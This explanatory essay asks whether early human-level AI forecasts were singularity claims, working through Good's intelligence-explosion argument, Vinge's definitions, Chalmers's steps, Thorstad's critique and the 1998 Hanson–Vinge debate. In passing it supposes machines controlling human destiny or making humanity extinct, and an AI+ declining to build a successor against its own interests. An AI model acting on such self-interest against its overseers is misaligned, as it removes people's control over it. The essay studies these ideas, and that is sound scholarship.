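# Whether early forecasts of human-level AI were singularity claims

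## The question and the terms it depends on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a useful guide to it. Writers began to use the phrase in the early 1980s, about twenty-five years after AI researchers started forecasting machines as intelligent as people, and it spread over the following two decades. Later writers often count two of those researchers, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, among the first singularity thinkers. Whether they were depends on what counts as a singularity claim. Loosely, it is a claim that technology will bring a break in history, but people who use the word "singularity" disagree about what kind of break.

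The date in a forecast of human-level AI does little to show whether the forecast was a singularity claim. Of two people who expect machines to match human intelligence by 2040, one might expect a very useful new technology, after which history goes on much as before, while the other expects machines to take over the design of machines and leave people far behind within a couple of years. Both would give the same answer if surveyed only about the date. In a 1972 survey, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, reports that 27% thought it would take 20 years or less, 32% thought 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought more than 50. These figures don't show what the respondents expected to happen next.

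Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work an ordinary person can do. Superhuman AI is a machine clearly better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, whether human engineers built it up over fifty years or it appeared overnight. A self-improvement loop is a process in which machines improve machines, so that each gain helps produce the next. An intelligence explosion is a self-improvement loop strong enough to take machines far past human intelligence in a short time. The British mathematician I. J. Good named it in 1965.

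A self-improvement loop can be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20, however many times the machine redesigns itself.

### Five sample forecasts

Five invented forecasts show how the pieces can come together or apart.

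- (A) Human-level AI arrives by 2040. The forecaster makes no further claim.
- (B) Human-level AI arrives by 2040, and superhuman AI by 2090, through steady work by human engineers.
- (C) Human-level AI arrives by 2040. The machines then redesign themselves and are far superhuman within two years.
- (D) Technology speeds up until people cannot follow it, but no machine is ever smarter than a person.
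- (E) Machines begin to improve machines, and the self-improvement loop stalls just above the human level.

Forecast A does not rule out later events, so someone who publishes A might privately believe C. This matters for old texts, because a writer's silence about later events is weak evidence that the writer expected none. B and C both end with superhuman AI, but they differ in who does the engineering and in how long it takes (fifty years in B, two in C). D includes an upheaval but no human-level AI, superhuman AI or machines that improve machines. E has a self-improvement loop but no explosion, so a passage in early AI literature in which machines improve themselves does not by itself establish that its author predicted an intelligence explosion.

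It is debatable how short the "short time" in an explosion has to be. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to popularise the singularity, called a transition that takes years a soft takeoff and one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours a hard takeoff. By that measure, even forecast C describes a soft takeoff.

### A real forecast close to A

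Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Histories of the field constantly quote this prediction, and writers often date it to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management*. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and quotes the paragraph around it, in which the prediction looks less simple.

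In that paragraph, Simon discussed how work would be divided between people and machines. He separated the technological claim that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years from the economic claim that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. His examples were some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving" (problems with no set procedure) and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI.

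That doubt is reasonable but probably too strong. Comparative advantage concerns who is *relatively* better at a task. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the textbook case of two people, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It can still be more efficient for the other person to do all the secretarial work. Similarly, people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at every job, so Simon's economics is compatible with taking "any work" literally.

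Simon's other remarks are mixed evidence on whether he was forecasting human-level AI. Langlois reads his 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation as clear that people and computers have fundamentally different strengths. The first strength Simon credited to people was the brain's use as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, and human-level AI needs that generality. But he was describing what people still had in 1960, and he forecast that twenty years later they would keep their advantage in only "some kinds" of open-ended problem solving. In a 1957 talk, which Muehlhauser also quotes, Simon had gone further, saying that in what he called a visible future the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive" with the range open to the human mind.

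On balance, this looks like a forecast of human-level AI, or of something just short of it, for about 1980. It doesn't match A perfectly, because Simon also described what would follow. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's day-to-day work and somewhat more of the maintenance of the system that did it. This difference from A takes the forecast further from a singularity, since he described an ordinary economy with different jobs for people, and no machine in the quoted passage designs a better one.

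### Where the word came from

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to technological change in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, who had died the year before. Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving in an orderly way, and an essential singularity is the most irregular kind.

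Much later writing relies on this sentence. Ulam did not date the conversation or put the words in quotation marks, so either he or von Neumann may have chosen the word "singularity". The sentence contains no reference to thinking machines or to minds greater than human ones. It directly follows von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Of the five sample forecasts, it is closest to D.

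Vinge used the word differently from the start. He recalled in a 2001 interview that he first said "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is from his short piece in *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote in the *Omni* piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge drew this comparison from physics and stated the cause explicitly. He was describing a prediction barrier, a point beyond which people cannot foresee events because smarter minds shape them.

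Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's sentence, but Vinge thought that von Neumann, the first recorded user of the term, meant something different by it. In Vinge's view, von Neumann was still thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

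Minsky's best-known forecast, a quotation in *Life* magazine in 1970 that he later disowned, came twelve years before the *Omni* piece. The word "singularity" was not yet in common use in this sense, so we can't infer much from its absence in what he and his colleagues wrote then.

As the term spread, it picked up further meanings. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a speaker credits Vinge with the idea and describes it as a time when change is so fast that people are overwhelmed by trying to keep up, which is what forecast D predicts. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was mocking singularity enthusiasts as victims of an illness. In 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* described the singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, "if not stronger". By that definition, forecast A would already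 be a singularity claim. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, but described it as a continuing climb with no single tipping point.

### Several senses of one word

In a short essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides singularity talk into three schools (Yudkowsky 2007). He gives each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

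The Accelerating Change school's chief advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change builds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as the past. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones (growth by a constant percentage per unit of time), so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. The Event Horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could work out what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky counts himself and Good in the third school, the Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises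 intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and superintelligence follows quickly. A machine whose gains halve each time falls well below that threshold.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The description is worthless if the future is unpredictable, and the old doubling time no longer holds if machines do the research at machine speed. A writer can still accept all three core claims, so a passage that fits one school does not exclude its author from the others.

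Three years later, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion are close to Yudkowsky's schools. Others have little to do with AI, such as a crisis caused by growing complexity, a shift to new forms of social organisation, or the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Sandberg also separates three ideas that people often merge: technology that speeds up the making of better technology, smarter systems that improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, and the mere emergence of superintelligence.

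The last meaning on Sandberg's list is infinite progress in a finite time, like a mathematical singularity, where a quantity in an equation becomes infinite at a finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, think this plausible as a forecast, but he complains that the name has led critics to assume that every singularity claim involves an infinity and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge had already answered this in 2005, when he said that in the mathematical analogy some regularity breaks down, but nothing has to become infinite.

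Sandberg reduces his nine meanings to three groupings, which are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's three schools. The agreement is not independent, since he cites Yudkowsky for it, along with earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His third grouping, "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence", combines two things, and forecast B includes only the second. In B, human engineers make machines far smarter than people over half a century, without an intelligence explosion. Whether B is a singularity claim therefore depends on whether the word refers to the smarter minds or to the explosion that is supposed to produce them.

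## The view that a singularity requires an intelligence explosion

On the strict definition, a singularity claim has to include an intelligence explosion, so forecast B is not one. The philosopher David Chalmers cautiously defends this usage in *The Singularity* (2010). He notes that people also use the word loosely, for ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and in a near-mathematical sense, for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He writes that the core sense is "perhaps" a moderate one, in which an intelligence explosion happens through the mechanism that I. J. Good described in 1965.

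### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) sets out the mechanism, starting by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument therefore starts well above human-level AI. Good separately forecast, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that people would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

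Good's next premise is that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. This is hard to deny, but making a better computer also takes experiments, materials and factories, and a machine can surpass people at thinking without having any of them. Good also compares his machine with individuals, whereas large groups of people design computers. A machine that is better than every single engineer could therefore still be worse at the job than the industry that built it. This is less likely if the machine is far better than any individual, as Good's definition requires, or if thousands of copies of it are running.

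Good concludes that the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, but does not say what they would be better than. Chalmers fills in this step. If people designed the machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since it is better at design than people are, it can design something more intelligent than that best machine, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

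Good then says that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which is the weakest part of his argument. The premises establish that the machine *could* design a better one, not that it would. They also don't establish how large each gain would be or how long it would take. In forecast E, the machines keep improving one another but make very little progress overall. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel remark that Good's notion was more about how the explosion begins than about its extent or later speed.

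A parody of Good's argument shows how much it depends on facts about machines. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), reports that a teacher in a Berkeley audience proposed training a "superteacher" who is better than every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, the superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the process anyway. Only the first two doubts also apply to machines, and a defender of Good has to answer them with evidence about AI design.

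Good concludes that if the explosion happens, people need never invent anything again, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In his abstract he adds that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, and he declines to guess what principles they will use. Although he wrote before anyone applied the word "singularity" to AI, his forecast therefore includes a break in history and a cause for it.

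### Chalmers's version

Chalmers spreads Good's argument out into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

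- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". The time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps.

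He gives two arguments that AI will arrive at all. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Nor is copying a brain into a computer, since a more faithful copy is not a cleverer one. Programs and learning algorithms, however, nearly always have room for improvement. Chalmers also expects that if the first AI did come from a copied brain, studying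 it would soon help people find an extendible method. An opponent of this step could argue that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, but either would be quite a coincidence.

Human engineers could do all of this work by extending the method themselves, as they do in forecast B. The self-improvement loop is essential only to the step from AI+ to AI++, where Chalmers uses Good's reasoning.

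That step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a system that becomes more intelligent always becomes better, in the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, the process stalls, as in forecast E.

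The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the gains can't shrink below that amount. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a machine will always be able to produce a successor that meets the definition. Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the twenty-six commentaries on his article focused on it.

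Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, or people or machines not wanting to continue. He doesn't define it as whatever would prevent a singularity, since that would make the argument trivial. Diminishing returns are a separate obstacle, because then the systems lack the capacity itself. Another separate obstacle is that machines might improve explosively in one ability, such as programming, without becoming much better at anything else people care about. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a more intelligent successor is against its own interests. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that an explosion will happen.

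### Thorstad's definition and his doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad adopts the strict definition but argues against the hypothesis. He defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing, or that machines could have much of it. Thorstad grants both points for the sake of argument.

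The growth has to accelerate for a sustained period, and Thorstad argues that even exponential growth is often too slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, it takes 20 years, which is still hardly an explosion. Most models therefore assume faster growth. In the model he takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

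The discontinuity is the point at which machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people firmly control human destiny. People might live on as digital copies of themselves if things go well, but the machines could make humanity extinct or irrelevant if they don't.

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence, but he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. These views are consistent only if a forecast of human-level AI is not already a singularity claim. His holding both views is some evidence that the strict definition marks a real disagreement.

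His doubts are about growth. He says the hypothesis is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as more of them are found. For example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Growth also faces physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, he says exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that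 computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers has very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, whose design ability was somewhat greater than an average person's and who helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing similar. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that nobody denies growth can be fast at that stage. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

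Both criticisms are fair, although Chalmers offers the example only to make the thesis plausible.

The evidence that ideas become harder to find is less decisive. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already pointed out that human researchers never reinvested their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers, so cleverer researchers will meet it too. No doubt they will, but his own figures suggest that the difficulty may grow slowly. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity kept doubling every two years. Capacity therefore doubled about twenty-one times while research effort doubled a little over four times. If machines did the research, and their output doubled once for every five doublings of capacity,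 chips would keep improving at the same pace. If their output grew faster, chips would improve faster too. This calculation leaves out factories and raw materials, where Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is much stronger.

His evidence from games depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had conceded a related point in 2010, that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Until someone relates a scale of intelligence to the ability to design machines, such figures are weak evidence for either side.

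*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so doubts about the most extreme models don't rule out an explosion.

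Thorstad gives good reasons not to be confident that an intelligence explosion will happen, but weaker reasons to be confident that it won't. His doubts don't affect which old texts count as singularity claims, because a text can forecast an explosion even if the forecast is wrong.

### An explosion is different from a speed-up

Yudkowsky distinguishes the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general economic or technological speed-up. His example of a speed-up is the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains. The world economy in this model doubles in months because owners can turn computers directly into skilled workers. Yudkowsky grants that this is startling, but the model includes no agent smarter than any existing human, so it cannot be used to test whether such an agent would invent still smarter ones.

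Yudkowsky also returns to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time using the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The example shows that the speed of a loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much each cycle adds, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as an argument that AI will behave like uranium.

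He describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", the improvements die out. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's research and growth speeds up, but no single machine pulls far ahead and people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware and quickly becomes vastly more intelligent. Machines help improve machines in all three, but only an intelligence explosion meets the strict definition.

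### What the loop adds

The best reason for the strict definition is that without the loop, a singularity claim adds little to an ordinary technological forecast except a date and a level of ability. Without the self-redesign, forecast C is just that machines will reach the human level by 2040 and be far superhuman by 2042. That would be a surprising forecast, but it would include no reason for the change of pace. The loop provides a reason, because past researchers had roughly the same brains from one generation to the next. If researchers themselves become more intelligent with each round of research, past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones, and the word "singularity" refers to something definite.

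The self-improvement loop also does not depend on when the first ultraintelligent machine is built. Good's forecast failed because the twentieth century ended without one, but this neither strengthens nor weakens his argument about what such a machine would do.

Forecast C counts as a singularity claim on this definition. If "far superhuman" means a thousandfold increase, intelligence in C has to double roughly every ten weeks for two years. Forecasts A and D do not count, because A stops at human-level AI and D describes a speed-up without any machine smarter than a person. Forecast E does not count either, because its feedback loop does not lead to an explosion, making it a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

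B is the difficult case. Its machines could do a lot of engineering themselves from 2040, but human engineers still make all the improvements for another fifty years. The forecaster needs to explain why. Once superhuman AI arrives in 2090, Good's argument applies to it, so anyone who accepts that argument will see B as an unfinished version of C. The strict definition still excludes B, because it classifies forecasts by what they claim, not by what might follow from them.

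Chalmers's definition of a singularity is narrower than the conclusion of his argument. He concludes only that there will be AI++ (AI far beyond human level) before too long, and patient human engineers could in principle build it. In his 2012 reply, however, he defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. He adds that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity".

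### The people whom the definition leaves out

Many self-described singularity forecasts do not include an intelligence explosion, or include one only incidentally. Vinge quotes Good's argument at length, but he considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, however it comes about. Chalmers notes that even in Vinge's fiction, machines that design smarter machines play a smaller part than one might expect. Kurzweil and Altman both describe a gradual singularity. The definition therefore needs some defence, because it makes the word's main populariser a doubtful case.

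Defenders of this view usually argue that the word "singularity" has broadened from its original meaning. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965 and that later authors called it the "technological singularity". On this account, the intelligence explosion is the original idea, and "singularity" gained its other meanings through careless use.

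This view is only partly right about the history. Good's idea came before Vinge's use of the word "singularity", but the word had other meanings before anyone used it to name Good's explosion. Ulam's 1958 sentence is about accelerating technology, and Vinge's 1983 piece is about a prediction barrier. Chalmers's understanding of the word has also changed. When he first met it in 1997, he thought the crucial idea was that all of human history might converge on a single point. In 2013 Yudkowsky himself wrote that people now often used "Singularity" for the economic speed-up, and he kept "intelligence explosion" for the thesis he wanted to discuss.

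The strict definition is therefore better as a proposal for how to use the word "singularity" than as a description of what it has always meant. It may also exclude fewer early writers than expected. Chalmers recalls that before he knew the word, he came across Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which he says Moravec discusses the idea of an intelligence explosion.

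## The view that smarter-than-human minds are enough

Under a broader definition, any forecast of smarter-than-human minds is a singularity claim, no matter what produces those minds or how long they take to arrive. Forecast B therefore qualifies, even though it has human engineers taking fifty years to reach superhuman AI. The definition comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, although his best-known essay describes a fast runaway so vividly that some critics took speed to be part of the definition.

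### What Vinge argued

Vinge's January 1983 piece in *Omni* states the idea in its simplest form. In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, the arrival of greater intelligences is enough to take the world "far beyond our understanding". The passage does not mention machines improving other machines, and its claim does not depend on how fast events move afterwards. As evidence, Vinge cited the trouble science-fiction writers were having with the distant future. In a later part of the passage, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he says that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

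In his much more detailed 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

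Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for the route through networks and interfaces, was probably much easier because it starts from minds that already work. Hal Finney (1998) pointed out in an online discussion that the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from technology that joins people into a group mind, not from advanced AI.

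Vinge based the date on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and which most of the four routes depended on. The writer Charles Platt had remarked to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought this range reasonable in his 2003 notes to the essay, which are included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

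The hardware argument was less precise than these dates suggest. Vinge reports that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years, in 2012, and the larger in about 66 years, in 2058, well outside the window. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so powerful hardware would not be enough.

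Vinge's reasons for thinking that people cannot see past the singularity are mostly analogies. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Vinge argued that machines that did this even faster would bring a change as great as the one from animals to people. He called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and a mind that is better in kind "strongly superhuman." He doubted that speed alone could produce a strongly superhuman mind, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, so ordinary ideas about the self would no longer apply.

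These are good reasons to expect that people would fail to describe such a world in the detail a novel needs, but weaker reasons to think that nothing about it can be foreseen. Vinge himself predicted quite a lot about it, including very fast communication between minds and a continuing use for machines of roughly human ability.

### Three claims in one essay

The essay claims that superhuman minds will exist, that progress will then speed up, and that people cannot foresee what follows. Some of these claims could be true without the others. In a 1998 debate about Vinge's concept, Nick Bostrom called the three claims Superintelligence, Verticality and Unpredictability. He asked whether there would still have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third did not.

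Vinge expected superhuman minds to make progress much faster, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He also said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway. He wrote that a month or two after the event, or a day or two, people would be in the post-human era. The future he expected in 1993 therefore certainly included an intelligence explosion.

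It is harder to say whether the explosion is part of Vinge's definition, because he calls both superhuman intellect and the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. He describes the runaway this way when discussing how the singularity might fail to happen. In that scenario, people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, so hardware stops improving, no machine ever wakes up, and there is no runaway. Superhuman minds and the runaway are both absent in this scenario and both present in his main one. Since neither scenario has the minds without the runaway, as forecast B does, neither settles which of the two he considered essential.

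Vinge's later statements favour the view that smarter-than-human minds are enough. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that a hard takeoff could take a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, or perhaps more than a century. He treated both as possible forms of the singularity, although a transition lasting a century is not an intelligence explosion. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

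### The debate of 1998

Vinge had already given his clearest answer in the debate to which Bostrom contributed. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he organised the debate because conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but did not send comments.

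Several contributors attacked the prediction barrier, and Vinge's strong wording had made that easy. He had told *Wired* in a 1995 interview (extract reproduced by Elon University) that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy 2019), called it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He thought they could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Bostrom argued that the creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that much of its later behaviour would follow from those values.

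Hanson objected that the ability to understand other minds does not simply decline as the gap in intelligence grows. Goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so they should be able to understand even much more capable minds in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

In a selection of posts from the mailing list by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Finney points out that insects deal with people fairly well without understanding them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and cockroaches and lice thrive around people. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to them. The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because natural selection had many generations to fit these insects to life around people, and many other species did not survive the process.

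In his replies, Vinge said he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to find a more moderate picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person but can draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He was still confident of a milder claim, that progress under superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson found little to object to in that claim.

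The dispute then moved to timing, which Hanson now considered the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear sometime in the next billion years and make a world that is very hard to imagine. Vinge seemed to be saying that the AI would arrive within decades and transform the world in only a few more years. Few people would endorse this, and Hanson wanted an argument for it.

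The philosopher Max More, who predicted a surge rather than a singularity, also objected to the timing. He doubted that superhuman AI would follow quickly from human-level AI, since human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. He also doubted that superhuman AI would change everything within weeks, because it would have to work with slower people and organisations.

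Vinge answered More's first doubt by saying that most people he met, unlike More, found human-level machines hard to believe in and the step beyond them easy. This gives no reason to think that More was wrong. Vinge then described how progress might stop even earlier, if the usefulness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount of usefulness, and engineers who tried to build very complex systems would keep failing.

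Vinge answered More's second doubt by referring him to the reply to Bostrom. In a passage Hanson quotes from that reply, Vinge called fast change "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He based this expectation on the same comparison with evolution that he had used in 1993. Hanson complained that Vinge had rephrased the claim without defending it. He understood Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he argued that this fitted history badly. Progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

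Finney replied that computers still supplied only a small share of the world's thinking power in 1998, and that their effect might become visible only when they supplied most of it. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that it might give a doubling time of about two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson's historical examples refute a simple link between processor speed and progress, but they are weaker evidence against such a threshold, which computers had not yet crossed.

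On 16 September, Vinge summed up his point for the list by saying that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress less understandable than past ones. He treated a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all as separate possibilities to plan for. If he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff first and people never learning to manage complex software second. He gave a lower rank to a merging of humanity and its machines into something like a single organism, which he expected to be "very gentle".

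Hanson conceded: "O.K. Uncle". He had organised the debate on the assumption that Vinge had a specific concept in mind. He now concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come when superhumans did, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. This is a fair reading of Vinge's two statements, and it answers the question that the 1993 essay left open. The complaint that Vinge would not defend his views on speed is a little harsh, because he did offer the comparison with evolution, although it was a weak argument.

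*Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson 1998) quotes Yudkowsky, who thought that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract, and that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. Abstractness is a weakness in a theory, but it matters less in a definition, which only has to distinguish some forecasts from others.

### Which forecasts count

By Vinge's two statements, forecasts B and C are both singularity claims. B counts even though nothing in it happens fast. Its fifty years between human-level and superhuman AI would make it an ordinary soft takeoff. A does not count, because it stops at human-level AI. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if people could build a machine equal to a person, they could no doubt build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, but the forecaster in A does not predict this.

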